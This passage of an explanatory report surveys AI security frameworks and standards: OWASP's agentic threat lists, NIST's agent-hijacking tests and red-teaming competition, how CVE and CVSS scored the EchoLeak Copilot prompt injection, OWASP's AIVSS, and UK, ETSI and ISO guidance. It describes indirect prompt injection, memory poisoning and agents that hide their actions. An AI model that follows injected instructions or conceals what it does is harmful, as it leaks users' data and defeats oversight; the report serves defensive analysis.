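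Faults can also pass from one agent to another. A language model sometimes hallucinates, producing something plausible but false. In OWASP's example, one agent mistakes an anomalous payment for a legitimate one, and the agents after it confirm the mistake and act on it. Having a second agent check the first helps only if their errors are reasonably independent. If each independently misses one bad payment in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if the second merely agrees with the first one's report, they will still miss one in ten. OWASP recommends requiring several agents to agree on critical decisions, but copies of the same model that read the same poisoned document may well all agree on the wrong answer.

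An attacker can also deliberately reduce human approval to a formality. OWASP describes an attacker who floods reviewers with thousands of low-priority requests so that they approve a large fraudulent payment without checking it properly.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025 OWASP published a shorter list for agents. Its launch post, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives these entries and examples:

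| Entry | What happens | Example in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. | EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent operates beyond its intended scope, for example with leaked credentials. | none named |
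| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running. | an exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input leads the agent to run harmful code. | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False stored information changes later behaviour. | an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
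| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents. | none named |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each. | none named |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. | none named |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own initiative. | an incident with Replit's coding agent |

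Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but their post names a case for only six of them. Two of the other four, ASI07 and ASI08, cover faults that spread between agents or automated steps, which is where agents differ most from older systems. A company with a single assistant can reasonably give those two less attention for now.

The entries overlap as much as those in OWASP's list for language models. The price list leak, for example, involves a hijacked goal, a misused tool and abused privileges. PointGuard AI acknowledges that privilege abuse often follows from prompt injection.

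OWASP's agent documents are also unclear about whether some entries need an attacker. Its threats paper defines misaligned behaviour (T7) as arising without direct malicious input, then illustrates it with an attacker who uses prompt injection to make an assistant steal data and hide the theft. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of misalignment and self-directed action, whereas the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a summary by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as compromised or malicious. The difference matters because better mail filtering might stop an agent from being hijacked but not from going wrong by itself.

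The list's main principle is "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, another vendor's summary, explains this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what a program can access, by also limiting what it can decide. For example, the manager's assistant might have access to her outbox but not be allowed to choose when to send a message.

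More than 100 people contributed to the list, and OWASP (2025) reports that the review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, among them Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy. Such broad review should catch many errors, but it also means that the frameworks for agents aren't independent. Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, and employees of Zenity, which supplied many of MITRE ATLAS's agent techniques, were core contributors to OWASP's threats paper. Tech Jacks Solutions presents OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO as having converged on the same problem, but because of this overlap their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

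Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems, also from 2025, refers to OWASP's threats paper as well. It approaches the boundary problem differently, by sorting failures into security and safety and separating those that are new with agents from those already present in other AI systems. A company could use the second distinction to decide which parts of its existing AI risk assessment it can keep.

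### The hijacking test

A test that NIST's US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) published in January 2025 is a good reason not to rely on threat lists when testing an agent. The report, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, covers agent hijacking, indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. Its four environments, Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking, each have tools that an agent can use. In every scenario the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models on AgentDojo at resisting such attacks.

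The researchers and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had kept aside, to avoid counting attacks that worked only on the tasks used to write them. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

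A tester who used only the known attacks would have reported that the agent resisted almost nine in ten attempts. Following a taxonomy would not have corrected this, because the weak and strong attacks belong to the same class. Testers can use a framework as a reminder to try indirect injection, but the result depends on the exact wording of the attack, and developers have had time to prepare their models for published wordings. A useful test report would therefore include how much effort the testers put into new attacks, as well as which categories they covered.

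The researchers also looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but success rates and harm varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and was very dangerous. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but the damage would be serious enough that a company should still prepare for it.

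When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent. It would have been close to 100 per cent if every attack had a 57 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, so some attacks must have failed much more consistently than others. Repeated attempts are a serious problem when an attack sometimes works, but they don't guarantee that every attack will eventually succeed.

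These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from a test of one 2024 model in a simulated office. About a year later, CAISI described a much larger test in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In the competition, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

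Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so that result is less damning than it sounds. A model that failed once in that many attempts would be far safer than one that failed every tenth time. The models differed sharply, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that the most useful test cases to collect are attacks that succeeded against the most robust models, though testing a new model will still require new attacks.

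### From lists to enforcement

In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers the security and identity of agents and how they work with one another. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP expects the standard to extend existing guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", in which software checks an agent's actions as it runs and can block them.

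Such a check, like the shop's cap on refunds, can still work after an attacker has manipulated the model, and a shared standard could save each company from inventing its own. But OWASP's announcement includes no test results, and the protection will depend on the rules each company writes. If a rule bans only emailing price lists to strangers, for example, the manager's assistant can still send them one in a calendar invitation.

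## Recording and scoring AI vulnerabilities: CWE, CVE and CVSS

A company can learn from a threat list that its assistant might leak data. If someone then finds that a particular product does leak data, its maker and customers need a shared name for the flaw and some idea of how urgent it is. Computer security has three linked systems for this. CWE names types of weakness, CVE assigns ID numbers to individual vulnerabilities, and CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates their severity from 0 to 10.

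The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary, international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which make the affected products, assign each vulnerability a number. According to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, a researcher reports a flaw, the authority confirms it and assigns the number, and a public record follows. The record usually gives a CWE type and a CVSS score. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add its own score. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the total at about 327,000 records in April 2026.

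With ordinary software, a customer can look up the CVE number, see which versions have the flaw, install the patch and check that the new version is running. Almost every one of these steps is more complicated with AI products.

### Four weaknesses specific to AI

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category that MITRE added to CWE on 30 April 2026, has four members:

| Entry | Official name | In plain terms |
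|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism | A recognition system can't cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it. |
| CWE-1426 | Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | A product uses a model's output without checking it properly. |
| CWE-1427 | Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text act as instructions. |
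| CWE-1434 | Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters | Someone has set a model's controls, such as the degree of randomness, unsafely. |

Four is a small number compared with the 23 attack identifiers in NIST's taxonomy. MITRE explains that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. For example, "poisoning" is something an attacker does, but the underlying weakness may be that a company never checked where its data came from, a mistake people make with all kinds of software. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from such common weaknesses, so a short list isn't necessarily incomplete.

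MITRE's entry on prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, shows how hard AI-specific weaknesses are to fix. In its first example, a user enters two CWE numbers and a chatbot explains the difference between them. An attacker instead enters a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots. MITRE recommends rejecting anything that isn't a well-formed CWE number, which works because legitimate input has a fixed form. The shop from the earlier sections can't use this fix because legitimate emails can contain any text.

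In the second example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions, and an attacker obtains the token by asking about it. MITRE adds an instruction to refuse such requests and calls the risk "significantly mitigated", but warns that nobody can confirm the dangerous behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. Its last suggestion, to keep secrets out of the prompt, is the only one that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

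CWE-1427 may not cover indirect prompt injection, the most worrying form of the attack. MITRE tells people who label vulnerabilities that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking might need a different entry, since the root cause may be different. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page on a European site that republishes vulnerability records, listed only 19 vulnerabilities of this type, the newest from August 2026. One is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The low count is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because companies also file such flaws under other types.

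### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that it was open to indirect prompt injection and reported several versions of the attack to Microsoft, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. An attacker could plant instructions in content that Copilot would read, and Copilot would then leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak.

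Field Effect, a security company, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, that customers had nothing to install, and that there was no evidence of real attacks. The public record appeared on 11 June. GCVE (2025) reproduces it:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Description | An attacker without authorisation can use "Ai command injection" to make Copilot disclose information. |
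| Affected version | none given |
| Tag | exclusively hosted service |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, injection |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3, critical |
| NVD's score | 7.5, high |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed the weakness type as CWE-77 (command injection) in August 2025, but Microsoft had changed it to CWE-74 by February 2026. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, is a subtype of CWE-77, which is a subtype of CWE-74, so the change moved the label further from prompt injection. This is defensible given MITRE's warning about indirect injection, but it means that anyone who searches CVE records for CWE-1427 will miss one of the best-known prompt injections.

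### How one flaw scored 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft and NVD both used CVSS version 3.1, which turns a set of judgements into a numerical score. Each score comes with a vector that records those judgements in shorthand. Microsoft's vector begins AV:N/AC:L, meaning that the attack works over a network and has low complexity.

| Judgement | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network, 0.85 | network, 0.85 |
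| Attack complexity (AC) | low, 0.77 | low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none, 0.85 | none, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | none, 0.85 | none, 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | changed | unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | high, 0.56 | high, 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | low, 0.22 | none, 0 |
| Availability (A) | none, 0 | none, 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

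The last three combine into a measure of harm. For Microsoft's judgements, this is:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. In that case CVSS uses a special formula for impact and multiplies the total by 1.08:

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

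score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.293, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

With NVD's judgements, the combined harm is only 0.56. The scope is unchanged, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Most of the difference comes from scope. The scope changes if Copilot and the documents it reads are separate systems, but not if they are all one product, Microsoft 365. A changed scope alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6. The rest of the gap depends on whether the attacker altered anything. The description mentions only disclosure, which supports NVD's score, but the attacker did change how Copilot behaved. The record includes no reason for either choice. Microsoft gave the higher score, although one would expect a company to rate its own flaw lower.

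The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a different method, SSVC, which sorts flaws by the answers to a few questions instead of calculating a score. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA also changed its assessment, rating the technical impact "partial" at first and "total" three days later.

The GCVE record also includes a score from EPSS, an automated system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In mid-November 2026 the score was about 7 per cent, which ranked EchoLeak above about 94 per cent of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers a year and a half earlier, and customers cannot patch it themselves. A customer who used the score to decide what to patch first would therefore waste time on EchoLeak.

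### Which AI flaws get a number

CVE has no separate test for AI. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* summarises CVE's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak clearly qualifies because it was in a named product and exposed confidential data.

The CVE program was still discussing the harder cases in late 2025. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from 1 October describe a draft playbook by the program's AI working group on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE number. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The working group thought most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models. Board members also wanted clearer guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, a distinction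 that MITRE also finds difficult with CWE.

Whether an AI flaw gets a CVE number depends largely on the numbering authority. OpenAI (2025) numbers flaws in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, and it generally assigns no numbers to flaws on its servers. Microsoft gave a number to EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, but a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one. OpenAI's policy makes sense if the purpose of a number is to get customers to install a patch. But it makes counting CVE records a bad way to compare the two companies' security, and it leaves these flaws out of the vulnerability databases that rankings such as OWASP's draw on.

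NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that models should almost never get CVE numbers. It considers whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users fix it. NVIDIA says model extraction, membership inference and jailbreaks meet neither criterion. Any model that people can query freely is open to these attacks, so a number would add no new information. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes on a bad query and the database works as designed.

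But as David C pointed out, the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for language models, so making the application responsible doesn't mean that its developer can remove the flaw. NVIDIA's argument about usefulness is stronger. If one jailbreak works on ten companies' models, ten CVE numbers would give customers ten records but no patch. Models differ in how well they resist attack, as NIST's hijacking competition found, and a buyer would want to know this, but a test result would show it better than a CVE number.

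NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training. The poisoned model is a distinct file that a company can check for and delete. This is close to what CVE was designed for, although NVIDIA would often prefer to track such files through supply-chain checks.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE, CWE and NVD were designed for static flaws in code and lack support for flaws that come from data, and it calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE doubts that the two kinds of flaw are so different, because CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, and it makes little difference whether that behaviour comes from code, configuration or training. This argument works for naming weaknesses, but it doesn't explain how to handle a flaw that has no product version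 and no patch.

### Chance, tools and fixes nobody can check

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which in version 3.1 is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high otherwise, with no rating in between. An attack that works one time in ten could be rated either way, because a single attempt will probably fail, but at least one in a long series will probably succeed. If Microsoft had rated EchoLeak's attack complexity as high, its score would have fallen from 9.3 to 7.5.

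Severity also depends on what a deployment allows the model to do. MITRE calls the consequences of CWE-1427 "entirely contextual", and its examples range from an offensive remark to an attacker running code. Suppose a software company sells the shop's assistant to a thousand other shops. Some let it issue refunds, and others only let it answer questions about opening hours. A single CVE record would cover them all with one published score. CVSS lets each shop adjust the score to its circumstances, but the shop has to know which tools the assistant has and what those tools can reach.

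Fixes to AI systems are also hard to record and verify. The EchoLeak record lists no version number, so a customer can't check whether its employees are using the repaired Copilot. Even Microsoft can test only a sample of the ways an attacker might reword the instructions. Yet Microsoft's full vector also records that an official fix exists and that no exploit is known, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1 under an optional CVSS adjustment. That reduction is reasonable for a corrected line of code, but for a model it assumes without proof that the fix works.

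### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for the tools and freedom that a deployment gives an agent. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The assessor starts with a CVSS score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. OWASP combines these as follows:

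uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed description exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is low. The factors add up to 6.5, with the maximum score for memory and opacity and zero for tools. OWASP assumes that an exploit exists and that safeguards are weak.

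uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

That gives the flaw a high severity rating. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, because patching the underlying flaw would barely change the score. This advice is sound and follows from the formula, which separates the flaw from its setting in a way that CVSS doesn't.

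The numbers are less convincing. OWASP gives the assistant full marks for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". But OWASP's rubric gives full marks only to an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or generate or run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets half marks. Half marks would lower the score to 6.7, which is medium. The change in severity band matters because OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a band and act on differences between bands.

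The mitigation factor causes a bigger problem. Scores cannot exceed 10 before the factor is applied, so a flaw with strong safeguards cannot score above 6.7 or be rated high. OWASP's worst case of tool misuse starts with a CVSS score of 9.4 and reaches 9.9 with weak safeguards. With strong safeguards it would score 6.6, well below the CVSS score that OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". A company that is too optimistic about its safeguards could therefore rate a critical flaw as medium. OWASP says that the value of 0.67 is provisional and based on consensus, and that it will adjust the figure as companies report data.

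On CVSS alone, three of OWASP's ten example flaws are critical, three high, three medium and one low. On AIVSS, assuming no safeguards, seven are critical and three are high. These may be fair ratings of ten serious scenarios, but they give a security team with limited time little help in deciding which to fix first.

AIVSS also can't use EchoLeak's published scores directly, because it requires CVSS version 4.0 and both scores use 3.1. Version 4.0 replaces the scope question with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems, which would at least have made the disagreement between Microsoft and NVD easier to see. However, an assessor rating harm to other systems already has to consider which tools the agent can reach, and AIVSS then adds points for tools again.

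### Databases for AI flaws and incidents

The EchoLeak record has no field that marks it as an AI flaw, so researchers must find such flaws before they can study them. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself. One agent proposes a label and another criticises it. Like OWASP's classifiers, such a system can only use what the record contains, and Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is a single sentence.

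Other databases have a wider scope. The AI Vulnerability Database, a community project, also accepts reports of failures in models, including biased or unreliable output that no attacker caused. The AI Incident Database collects events in which AI systems harmed people or nearly did. Its material comes largely from press reports. Editors review submissions before publishing them and can check that a credible outlet reported an event, but they usually can't examine the system to find out what went wrong.

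MITRE's incident-sharing site relies on companies to report their own incidents, and participants receive anonymised accounts. A victim may reveal technical details there that it wouldn't give a journalist, but outsiders can't check or count the reports.

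## National agency guidelines, the UK code of practice, and the ETSI and ISO/IEC standards

National cybersecurity agencies publish advice meant to keep flaws out of products, while vulnerability records describe flaws already found. One set of agency guidelines from 2023 led to a British code of practice in January 2025 and a European Standard at the end of that year.

### The 2023 guidelines

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published the guidelines in November 2023 with 21 partner agencies. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* puts the number of countries at 18, including every member of the G7. China is not among them. Seventeen companies and research organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

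NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are mainly for providers, a term that covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under their own name. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for security because users usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks. The 17 guidelines follow a system through four stages:

| Stage | What providers should do |
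|---|---|
| Secure design | Teach staff about the threats, model the threats to the system, restrict what the AI can do, and consider security when choosing a model. |
| Secure development | Check suppliers, keep track of models, data and prompts, document them, and manage engineering shortcuts that will cause trouble later. |
| Secure deployment | Protect the infrastructure and the model, prepare for incidents, test before release, and make the secure settings the default. |
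| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor the system's behaviour and inputs, handle updates safely, and share lessons with others. |

Under the more specific advice, providers should treat model files from outside as untrusted code, because loading one could run a hidden program. They should share a cryptographic hash of each model as soon as they have trained it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that they have the genuine model. Providers should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

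Most of the guidelines are more general. The most useful one for the shop's assistant is to apply "appropriate restrictions" to the actions an AI component can trigger. The shop caps automatic refunds at 50 euros, but a 5,000-euro cap would also be a restriction, and the guidelines provide no way to tell which is appropriate. The guidelines are also hard to put into a contract because they describe what a good provider does ("You apply appropriate access controls") without distinguishing what is essential from what is desirable.

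### The UK code and its 13 principles

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, builds on the guidelines. It adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, and assigns each task to a role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. One organisation can have several roles. If the shop buys its assistant from a software company, the company is a developer and the shop is a system operator. The shop is also a data custodian if it decides which customer records the assistant may read.

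The code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it has to meet every requirement that applies to its role. The code marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Its 13 principles contain 72 provisions, of which 49 include a "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

| Principle | Mainly for | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
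| 1. Raise awareness of threats | developers, operators, custodians | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security as well as performance | developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
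| 7. Secure the supply chain | developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | developers | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Inform users and affected parties | not stated, but mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
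| 13. Dispose of data and models properly | developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

The requirements are concentrated in training, inventories and supply chains, while the provisions on human oversight, testing and monitoring are mostly recommendations. For example, developers must test a system before releasing it, but using independent testers is only recommended. A company can therefore meet every testing requirement without anyone except its own staff or customers having tried to break its product. One reason to keep independent testing optional is that a small company may not be able to afford it.

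The government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, and 80 per cent supported its plan for a code followed by an international standard. Support for the draft's 12 individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. The final code has 13 principles.

The respondents chose to take part and were judging a proposal that would not bind them, so their support can't show whether companies follow the code or whether it prevents attacks. The code sets no adoption target and no measure of success. A proper evaluation would test the same attacks on similar companies that do and don't follow the code, and would account for the likelihood that careful companies are more willing to adopt one.

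### From code to European Standard

The UK always intended the code to become an international standard. DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the text to the committee on securing AI at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and later update the code to match the resulting standard. ETSI published the result, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a technical specification (TS 104 223) in April 2025 and as a European Standard (EN 304 223) in December. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April and said it had 13 principles and 72 provisions, the same numbers as the code.

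A European Standard has more authority than a technical specification because national standards bodies vote on it. The approval process ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard* dates the public announcement to 15 January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia adopted it on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. Other standards bodies are writing separate standards to support the EU's AI Act.

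The provisions hardly changed. ETSI corrected a slip in the last principle, where the UK code said that secure disposal would "protect AI security issues", and added notes on how developers and operators correspond to roles in the AI Act. The European Standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the UK code.

ETSI's most useful change in the European Standard was to move 21 references to a list of background reading that a company doesn't need for conformance. The April specification had listed them as necessary for applying it. They included papers by Google, Cisco and Amazon and a NIST draft that NIST had already replaced.

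### One principle in three documents

The advice on monitoring is a good example of how the wording developed.

| Document | Key words | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security" | "you", the provider | not stated |
| UK code, 12.4 | "sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security" | operators and developers | "should" |
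| EN 304 223, 5.4.2-4 | identical to the code | operators and developers | "should" |

Between 2023 and 2025 the advice came to specify who should follow it and how binding it is, but it is only a recommendation. This principle requires only that operators log what the system and its users do. A separate provision recommends analysing the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour.

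The code and the standard also omit some of the guidelines' detail. The guidelines advised providers to log inputs such as prompts and suggested looking for hostile ones. The code and the standard refer to "system and user actions", and neither mentions detecting hostile inputs under this principle. An organisation could reasonably count a prompt as a user action, but a stranger whose email reaches the shop's assistant isn't obviously a user. If the shop logged only refunds and staff logins, it would have no copy of the email that caused a fraud.

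Suppose the assistant normally issues 20 refunds a day and one day issues 60. A shop that keeps a log but never reads it meets the standard's only requirement on monitoring, while ignoring the recommendations. To follow the recommendations, the shop must decide for itself how large a change matters, how soon someone must look at it and how long to keep the log.

### How to check conformity

EN 304 223 contains no tests or certification scheme. A companion guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement the provisions, and TS 104 216 is meant to explain how to assess systems against them. TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. The AI Standards Hub, which promotes work on AI standards, expects organisations to cite EN 304 223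 when they buy AI products and to use it as a basis for audits. The shop could therefore ask its supplier to declare that the assistant conforms, although the standard does not stop the supplier from judging this itself.

An assessor can easily check whether a company has an inventory or an incident plan, but provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to check. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI adopted it in December 2025, the same month David C argued in his NCSC essay that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. If "withstand" means no attack succeeds, probably no product built on a language model conforms. If it means most attacks fail, the assessor needs to know how many and which ones.

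The agent in the US hijacking test described earlier usually resisted the known attacks but not the strongest new one, so two assessors might both follow the standard correctly and disagree on whether it passes. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems even with controls. That supports the looser reading of "withstand" but doesn't set a threshold.

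The standard is also vague about the attacks themselves. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs separate treatment, but none of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection of any kind. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference as examples. An assessor who worked only from that list could test attacks against training data but miss indirect prompt injection, such as a malicious email sent to the assistant.

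### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. The closest to ETSI's is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO (2026) published in October 2026, on the 14th according to a Serbian catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2026). The standard explains how attackers can exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, the possible consequences, and how to detect and limit the attacks. ISO presents it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, its general standards on information security. It gives guidance, so a company can use it to choose safeguards but can't be certified for following it.

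Work on 27090 began in 2022, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) opened a draft dated April 2025 to public comment in Germany. A practitioner's blog post, *AI security standard 27090*, notes that the project started in the year ChatGPT appeared and uses it as an example of ISO's slow procedures. The post attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. ETSI turned the British code into a European Standard in less than a year, largely because it started with a finished text. ETSI's standard is free to download, whereas ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for 27090.

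ISO/IEC 24029 covers robustness, or how well a neural network keeps performing when its inputs vary. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess it. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, the mathematical proofs that Vassilev and colleagues count among the better defences against evasion. These proofs can show how far an input can change without altering the answer. That limit is closer to a measurable threshold than anything in EN 304 223, but the proofs don't yet scale to large models. It is also unclear what would count as a small change for the shop's assistant, because an attacker can rewrite the whole email.

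ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to manage its AI. A company can obtain a certificate for the standard. An auditor checks that the company has assessed the risks of its AI, chosen how to treat them and made people responsible for them, and that it reviews the results. A customer whose supplier holds a certificate knows that an outside auditor found this process in operation.

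A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that its AI assistant resists prompt injection. The auditor examines how the supplier manages its AI and doesn't have to attack the product. The supplier may have properly recorded the risk of fraudulent refunds and decided to accept it. The certificate also applies only to the part of the business the supplier chose, which may not be the part that makes the assistant. The standard covers much more than security, including the effects of AI on individuals and society. A buyer should therefore read the scope of the certificate and ask for the results of security tests.

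### Faster advice on agents

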